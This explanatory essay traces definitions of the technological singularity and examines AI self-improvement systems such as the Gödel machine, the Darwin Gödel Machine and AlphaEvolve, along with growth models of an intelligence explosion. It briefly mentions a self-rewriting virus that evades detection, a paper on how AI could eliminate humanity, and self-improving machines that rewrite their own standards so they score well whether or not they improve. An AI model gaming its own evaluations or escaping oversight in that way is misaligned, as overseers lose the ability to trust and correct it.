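# The technological singularity as self-improving AI, and whether it would end human-led invention

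## What is meant by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which people can no longer predict or control technological change. In most accounts, people build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at least as intelligent as themselves, those systems help build better ones, and change speeds up until nobody can follow it. The idea goes back to a remark made in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named it in the early 1980s, and the term has since acquired a confusing number of meanings.

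One popular definition today is that the singularity is the moment when AI becomes creative and starts to develop itself. People who accept this definition often conclude that machines would from then on plan and carry out all research, and that humans would stop leading invention. The strength of that inference depends heavily on how the singularity is defined. Some writers include the end of human leadership in the definition, while other definitions leave the question open.

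### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, in the simplest case because it has no finite value there. For example, 1/x is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists a similar dictionary sense, in which a measured variable reaches a value that nobody could measure. Physicists use the word for places where a theory breaks down. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which physicists generally take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon surrounds the centre. Light cannot cross this boundary from the inside, so an outside observer never sees what happens within.

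Writers on technology have used "singularity" to suggest an infinity, a breakdown or a horizon, often without saying which. The difference matters because even a quantity that doubles every year has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It becomes enormous within a century but is still finite on every date. Only growth faster than exponential can reach infinity by a definite date.

### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's period

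In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled an undated conversation with his friend, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not mention thinking machines in this passage. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

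"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood, rather than simply tending to infinity. Von Neumann and Ulam both knew this, but nobody can tell from one sentence whether von Neumann was joking about unpredictability or only wanted a strong phrase.

I. J. Good, a mathematician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, introduced the self-improving machine in his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The essay opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, and most of it discusses how a brain or a computer might handle meaning and memory. Later writers, including Vinge (1993) in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quote a short passage that defines an ultraintelligent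 machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind and made the first such machine the last invention people need to make. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, and Good declined to predict how, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

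Vinge defined the singularity as the point beyond which we cannot predict the future. He taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and he first ran into the problem as a novelist. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* (reproduced in part in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry), he predicted that humans would soon create "intelligences greater than our own". History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

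Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge set out the idea at length. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued mainly by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often only as fast as natural selection allows, through trials in the real world. Humans can run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could run such trials much faster still would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass the lower animals.

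Later accounts of Vinge's 1993 paper often omit two of its points. The first is that a computer that "wakes up" is only one of four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. The others are large networks combined with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. AI is therefore the best-known route to Vinge's singularity but not a necessary one, and he suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building it from nothing. The second point is his distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, because a dog's mind sped up to live a thousand years might still never reach a human insight.

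Vernor Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He thought this set him apart from von Neumann, who in Ulam's account seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. In a 1995 interview, recorded in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Vinge explained the word by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He gave a reason for this in a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, saying that after the arrival of a human-equivalent intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us". No other early author comes so close to making the loss of human-led invention part of the definition of the singularity.

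The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he used it for a period rather than a single moment. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he describes "a future period" of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", from business models to death. He also gives a different cause, the "law of accelerating returns". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises this law as a general claim that in both biological and technological evolution, each stage supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. When one technique runs out of potential, another takes over, and computers matter in this account because they are the current technique.

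Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, he chose that date because he expects machine intelligence to far exceed the sum of human brainpower by then. He does not count earlier advances because they do "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He says "our" because he expects people to merge with their machines, after which there would be no distinction between the two. If he is right, it makes much less sense to ask whether humans or machines lead invention, and anyone who asks is assuming a different singularity, in which the two remain separate.

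### Sorting the definitions

By 2007 people were mixing up the different meanings of "singularity", which irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the term himself. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research body he helped found, he divided the field into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's "accelerating change" school is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will expect too little change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's "event horizon" school is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that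 the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being as smart. The core claim of the "intelligence explosion" school of Good and Yudkowsky is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds, follows quickly.

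Yudkowsky pointed out that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who denies that anyone can predict that far ahead. They also contradict the explosion school, which expects the trend to steepen once minds running at the speed of transistors take over the work. Popular accounts regularly combine all three strong claims even though they are inconsistent.

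The strong claim about prediction is probably the easiest to resist. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that to know where Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still sensibly bet that Deep Blue will win. Because we can know a good deal about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, "unpredictable" is too vague unless someone specifies what cannot be predicted.

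Two years later Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in use. Most of them can be classed fairly easily as naming a trigger, a process or a result, though he did not sort them that way.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg lists | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society with it | Kurzweil, John Smart | Process |
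| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of new technology | Gary Flake | Process |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Process |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a mind smarter than any human | Singularity Institute | Trigger |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows any forecast | Vinge | Result |
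| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces or absorbs the old one | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Result |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off until it causes a crisis | Sornette, West | Result |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis | A moment within a process |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite on a finite date | Few, if any | Process, taken to its limit |

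The last row is the only one that uses the word in its strict mathematical sense, and hardly anyone defends it. Sandberg thought this sense caused trouble because critics hear "singularity", assume that believers expect a literal infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He treats the infinity as an idealisation. When a growth equation reaches infinity on some date, it may still indicate an abrupt change of regime near that date, since some factor that the equation leaves out will intervene before then. The inflexion point, the moment of fastest change, could well occur, but Yudkowsky objected that it is hard to see why it should matter apart from having a definition attached to it.

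Sandberg also noted ambiguities that apply across the list. A singularity might be local, with one project or machine pulling far ahead, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. It might take hours or generations. Writers also disagree about which feature justifies a special term: its suddenness, its uniqueness in history or the long trend behind it.

"AI becomes creative and starts to develop itself" describes a trigger for the singularity. It doesn't specify how fast the self-development goes, how long it lasts or what happens to people afterwards. A machine could meet this description and then improve itself by smaller and smaller steps until it stopped, with no intelligence explosion and nothing unforeseeable. The results could also come without the trigger. For example, Vinge's horizon might be reached through enhanced human brains, and von Neumann's through ordinary technological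 progress. Good's trigger is stricter because it requires a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity, whereas a machine could be inventive about AI design and mediocre at law or surgery.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. This scheme keeps the three terms apart, but it departs from Kurzweil, who uses "singularity" for a period of time rather than the state at the end of one. Each step in the scheme is also a separate hypothesis, so evidence that AI has begun to improve AI supports the mechanism but is, by itself, only weak support for the end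 state.

### Frontier models and what it takes to build one

Claims that the singularity has begun rest on what the newest AI systems can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Most are large language models. Their core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by hand as in an ordinary program.

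Engineers first choose a design for the network and collect a huge amount of text, computer code and often images. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. A network that predicts well has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, and an algorithm rewards it for responses that graders prefer or that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. Finally, they test the model for ability and danger, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A model that uses such tools to work through a long task on its own is called an agent.

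The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, stresses that present systems improve against objectives that humans supply, such as predicting a token or earning a reward. But agents can now write code and run experiments, which is largely what building a model consists of. "Self-developing AI" can therefore refer to very different degrees of automation. At the low end, a model writes some of the software that engineers use to train its successor. At the high end is the closed loop, in which AI designs its successor, gathers the data, runs the training, judges the result and starts again, with no human work or direction.

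### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Executives at the leading AI companies have recently begun to speak of the singularity in the present tense, borrowing the term "event horizon" from black holes. Klainerman recounts that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote in February 2025 that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Both men used the term to mean a point of no return. In Yudkowsky's scheme it means a limit on what anyone can foresee, which is a separate idea, since a process can be irreversible and still perfectly predictable. Crossing the horizon also doesn't mean reaching the singularity, because in a black hole the singularity is at the centre and a traveller passes the horizon first.

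By the summer of 2026, some AI leaders were saying outright that the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity", Altman said on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Musk, who had been saying much the same since January, gave a reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". All three lead or have led companies that develop AI, and investors are putting large sums into the prospect of self-improving systems, so it is fair to ask what evidence would convince each of them that he was wrong.

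Altman's sentence fits Kurzweil's usage best, because Kurzweil treats the singularity as a period, which people can be in. If Altman means that technology is changing quickly and speeding up its own development, the core claim of the accelerating-change school, he has a reasonable case. But Kurzweil's threshold is much higher, and nobody has shown that machine intelligence exceeds that of all human brains combined. Daily life has not changed irreversibly either. Axios observes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to reach ordinary firms and governments, which is a practical version of Sandberg's distinction between a local and a global singularity.

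Musk at least gives a criterion, but it is weaker than the definitions he seems to rely on. Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, while Musk says only "many things". Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and that alone did not bring on a singularity. AI has since become superhuman at vastly more things, and a machine superhuman at enough of them would amount to Good's machine. Musk does not say how many are enough, so his claim could be true while neither Good's nor Vinge's condition is met.

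Hassabis makes the weakest claim. His foothills metaphor means that the singularity is near but has not arrived. This forecast is compatible with almost every definition in Sandberg's table, so it is hard to refute.

Another definition is based on self-development. Axios describes the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". If any AI contribution to building AI counts, that moment has passed, since Anthropic says Claude is already helping to build more powerful AI. If the definition requires full recursive self-improvement, the moment has not yet come. Axios reports that the industry has not achieved it and that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure used to train frontier models. Klainerman takes this stricter reading. He grants that some systems now improve parts of their own learning machinery,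 but he finds nothing close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, and he expects people to keep producing the new ideas behind major advances. He and Altman also disagree about the future of AI, but much of their disagreement over whether the singularity has started is about how much self-development the word requires.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. An exponential curve has no singular point, so the term describes a process without implying a particular date.

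## What would make an AI creative and self-developing?

The popular definition of the singularity requires AI to become creative and to start developing itself. People were arguing about machine creativity a century before electronic computers existed, but self-development mostly concerned theorists until language models could write code. A system can meet either condition without the other, so each needs its own test.

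### Lovelace, Turing and Boden on creativity

Ada Lovelace raised the classic objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it might compose elaborate music if somebody worked out the rules of harmony for it, but in her view the ideas would still come from whoever wrote the instructions.

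Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. This is a weak reply, since dice can surprise us too. His better answer was that nobody can be certain their original work did not grow out of something a teacher taught them. If instruction by others rules out originality, it rules it out for most people as well. Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea in return, and he asked whether a machine could exceed the critical size.

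Lovelace's objection is weaker now that engineers no longer write the rules by hand. Nobody ordered a language model to use a particular metaphor, and its developers often cannot explain why it did. However, they still chose the training data and the objective, so one can still object that people supply the purpose, even if they no longer supply the steps.

The philosopher Margaret Boden made the question easier to test in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, whether it is new only to the mind that has it or new in all of history. The simplest kind of creativity combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Language models do this on request. Exploratory creativity finds something nobody had noticed within a conceptual space, which is a way of thinking with its own rules.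 A chess player who discovers a strong new opening is exploring, because the rules of chess stay the same. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. August Kekulé did this when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring, because chemists had until then pictured carbon compounds as open chains.

The requirement that the idea be valuable is harder for a machine to meet alone than it looks. In chess, the result of the game shows whether the opening was good. Kekulé had no such test for his proposal that benzene is a ring, so other chemists had to decide whether a ring was an acceptable kind of answer.

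### A ladder of self-development

The degrees of automation between simple tuning and a closed loop form a ladder with at least four rungs.

| Rung | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning | Adjusts settings that a programmer has left open | Choose the settings and the measure of success |
| Parts of AI research | Writes training code, prepares data, runs experiments | Choose the projects, combine the parts, judge the results |
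| Leading projects under supervision | Plans a project, runs it and decides what to try next | Set the goal, review the work, stop it if necessary |
| Closed loop | Designs, trains and tests its successor, which then does the same | Nothing |

The bottom rung is old and ordinary. For example, a program can try many learning rates, which control how far each training step adjusts a network, and keep whichever works best. The second rung is also in use. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI systems already help create better training data for their successors. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. This work also belongs mainly on the second rung, because writing code is different from choosing the project.

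The ladder measures how much people have handed over. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead classifies the changes a system makes to itself by what they achieve, and Zhang and colleagues adopt his classification in their paper on introspection. Self-modification alters a program without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve, which an intelligence explosion requires. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current systems at the weak level and find no deployed system that convincingly goes further.

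Whether a loop is closed and how high a system is on the ladder are separate measurements, and people who mix them up can easily exaggerate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and calls a loop closed whenever a system accepts its own changes without human review. A self-tuning program that runs unattended would qualify, although it is on the lowest rung of the ladder and will never design anything. In nearly all the surveyed work, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results and control deployment.

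### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the strictest account of a self-improving program. Schmidhuber named the program after the logician Kurt Gödel because it relies on formal statements that refer to themselves.

1. People write the starting software, which includes an ordinary problem-solver and a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's prospects.
2. They add axioms, which are exact statements about the hardware, the cost of each operation, the environment and the starting software itself.
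3. A proof searcher, which is part of the same software, tries out possible rewrites of the program together with possible proofs that they would help.
4. When it finds a proof that switching to a rewrite now has higher utility than not switching, the machine switches.
5. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

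u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the expected value given what the machine knows. The proof in step 4 must show that u(switch now) > u(do not switch). If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false and consistent axioms would not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine doesn't need to calculate either side exactly. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

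An improvement in this sense doesn't necessarily make the machine more intelligent. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one simple action forever brings the greatest reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and become stupid. In a different environment, it might spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware.

The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much with such improvements either. This seems wrong, because engineers constantly adopt changes after testing them, without proving anything. Search time is probably the bigger obstacle. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a fifty-instruction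 program gets a share of about one in 10^50, so even a program that runs quickly might not finish its proof in the machine's lifetime.

Even in this ideal, people keep the important role of writing the machine's first utility function. The machine may change its utility function only if the new one scores better according to the old one, so its aim still derives from the one people wrote, even if it conceives all the ideas and does all the work.

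### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but replaced proof with testing. They argue that nobody can prove in practice that even a simple change will help, since a new tool that helps one language model may hinder another.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program, called the scaffolding, that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own scaffolding. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their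 parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included viewing selected lines instead of whole files, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

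To test whether eighty rounds of trial and error would find something useful without recursion, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. It improved at first and then quickly levelled off, which is fairly good evidence that better agents were also better at producing improvements. The evolved scaffolding also helped models not used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffolding and 59.5% with the evolved one.

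The headline scores deserve some caution. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a scheme for evaluating claims of recursive self-improvement, includes a check for whether the reported score comes from the same tasks that selected the changes. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result comes from a subset of tasks that also helped to rank the agents, so it may be too high as well. The transfer between benchmarks is more reassuring, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original score, even though Polyglot played no part in its evolution.

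The system rebuilt its own tools, but it could not change the language model, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, all of which people had fixed. Zhang and Hu's team imagine a version that rewrites its own training script, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computing.

Related systems loosen some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent partly by how its descendants perform. This addresses a weakness in the original, which relies on the assumption that an agent good at coding tests is also good at improving itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the modification procedure editable.

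### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each edited program. It stores the results in a database and uses some of the better programs as examples in prompts for further edits.

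AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery concerns matrices, grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly, including when training AI. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4×4 total to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure for complex numbers that needs 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they do not work recursively on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known construction in about 75% of them and beating it in about 20%.

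In Boden's terms, this is highly skilled exploration. Mathematicians have known since Strassen that a procedure for multiplying matrices can be represented as a way of splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. AlphaEvolve searched this space better than anyone had before, but it did not invent the space or set the goal of using fewer multiplications.

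Engineers at Google also applied AlphaEvolve to the company's own computing. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that this saved 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it runs on. In this case AI did help to build better AI, although people chose the target, supplied the score and decided to use the result.

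Supplying the score can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Some of their thinking had shifted from solving the problem to specifying it.

### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question with at least three defensible answers. Under the auditing scheme, a loop is self-improvement if it changes the system that runs it, whether that means the model's parameters, its scaffolding, its memory or the component that makes the improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this definition, but AlphaEvolve's work on matrices does not, because the matrix procedure is a product separate from AlphaEvolve itself.

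John von Neumann set a stricter standard in his work on machines that reproduce. As Zhang and colleagues explain in the introspection paper, a sheet of paper in a photocopier doesn't copy itself, because the photocopier is not part of the paper. The Darwin Gödel Machine fails this standard because the language model that writes its edits is not part of the code it can edit.

The broadest account of self-developing AI counts the whole laboratory as the self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that recursive improvement can run through agents, people, evaluators and computers, without any single AI rewriting itself. This is a realistic description of frontier laboratories, where a model helps write the code that trains its successor, engineers check it, and the successor is a different network with different parameters. But this account is almost too broad,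 because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and few people would say that those computers were developing themselves.

A laboratory could well improve fast enough to matter without meeting von Neumann's strict standard, so that standard is a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance. But under the generous standard, the self that improves can include people who choose the aims and judge the results. If it does, its improvement cannot show that people have stopped leading.

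### What replaces human judgement

All these systems need some way to tell better from worse. This need is central to the survey by Chen and colleagues, who argue that anyone building an improvement loop is claiming that some signal can replace human judgement. They rank the signals by reliability. Formal checkers come first, because a correct proof checker never accepts a false proof. Running the code comes next, though a program can pass every test and still be wrong. AI models acting as judges rank below that, and a model's confidence in its own answers ranks last. The survey finds that self-improvement works best where the signal is most reliable, but presents this as a pattern across the literature rather than a measured law.

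In the Mirror Loop study, one of the experiments in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded themselves. Adding a single verification step in the third round raised the amount of new information again. A loop can also make a system worse. If training rewards confident answers, it reinforces the mistakes the system is most confident about.

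Some systems learn a surprising amount without human examples. In Absolute Zero, a language model writes its own problems and learns by solving them, starting with no tasks from people. Such methods still depend on people for a way to check the answers, and they do well mainly where a program can do the checking.

The hardest judgement to replace is deciding which questions deserve an answer. A self-improvement loop can have an accurate signal and keep getting better at something no longer worth doing, and nothing in the loop would detect the problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed line of research from coming up with the right questions. Judging proposals can be tested, and when researchers gave twelve frontier models 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already scored, the models were consistently too optimistic. There is no comparable test for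 coming up with the right questions. Future models may become much better at judging proposals, but that alone would not show whether they can choose what to work on.

### One condition without the other

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication procedure was new, surprising and valuable, but finding it did not change Gemini's parameters or AlphaEvolve's method of search. A system could make such discoveries for years without getting better at making them. *CARE* (2026) presents the reverse case, customer-service agents that review their past conversations, work out the causes of their errors and retrain automatically, while evaluation and deployment checks control which versions reach customers. These agents improve themselves, but the purpose of their job never changes. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's inventions, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, were already familiar to human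 engineers, though new to the agent.

Transformational creativity, the strongest form of creativity, can change what counts as a good answer. Similarly, the strongest form of self-improvement, for which Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended", can change its own criteria as well as the system. A machine that did both would come much closer to what people imagine when they talk about the singularity. It would also be very hard to assess, because a machine that rewrites its own standards will score well by them whether or not it has improved.

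## Would self-improvement run away, and would there be a single moment?

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for 80 rounds, but a run that short cannot show whether such a process would eventually speed up or taper off. A self-improving system runs away only if its gains make later gains arrive faster. Economists and computer scientists usually describe this with an equation, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about one number in it.

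### The growth equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here, A is AI capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the returns to research, or how much a gain in capability contributes to further progress. When r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. Doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement when r is below 1, and more than doubles it when r is above 1.

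Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If r = 1, then A = e^t, where t is the number of years. For any other r, A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)). With r = 0.8 this becomes (1 + 0.2t)^5, so after five years A is 2^5, or 32. With r = 1.2 it becomes 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, and the denominator reaches zero at five years.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
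| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, ordinary measurement error would make the three curves hard to tell apart. Four years later, one of them has reached infinity. Even the slowest curve shows a 32-fold gain in five years, but its percentage growth rate has halved by then and continues to fall.

The last column shows a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, which hardly anyone expects of real machines. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation could still be a good model if it fitted much of the growth better than an exponential does.

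### Where r comes from

Several recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort, since doubling the number of researchers usually produces less than twice as much. The exponent β, above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the equation gives slower than exponential progress. Jones thought technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown too.

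AI changes the supply of researchers. Let A now stand for efficiency, the amount of research labour that a given quantity of computing yields, and let C be the quantity of computing. Once AI does all the research, L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays roughly constant, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore runs away when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give r = 1.2, while swapping the two gives r = 0.8.

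The weak point of this derivation is the step L = CA, which treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this assumption implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Ord similarly argues that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence, though he regards it as something of a lower bound because an AI could also work on making itself smarter.

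The assumption that λ is constant is also doubtful. It means that doubling the workforce always speeds up research by the same proportion, however many millions of researchers there already are. According to an analysis published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, this is implausible because only so many useful research tasks can run in parallel. An explosion is still probable in this analysis once AI automates research, but it comes later than in the usual models.

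### How long each round takes

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly. But a laboratory must design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

The delay matters a great deal because, with rounds of fixed length, A cannot reach infinity by a definite date, whatever the value of r. Only finitely many rounds fit into the time, and each adds a finite amount. If gains arrive only once a year in the explosive case, where r = 1.2, A is 2 after the first round, 4.3 after the second, and about 76 after the fifth, by which time the continuous version has reached infinity.

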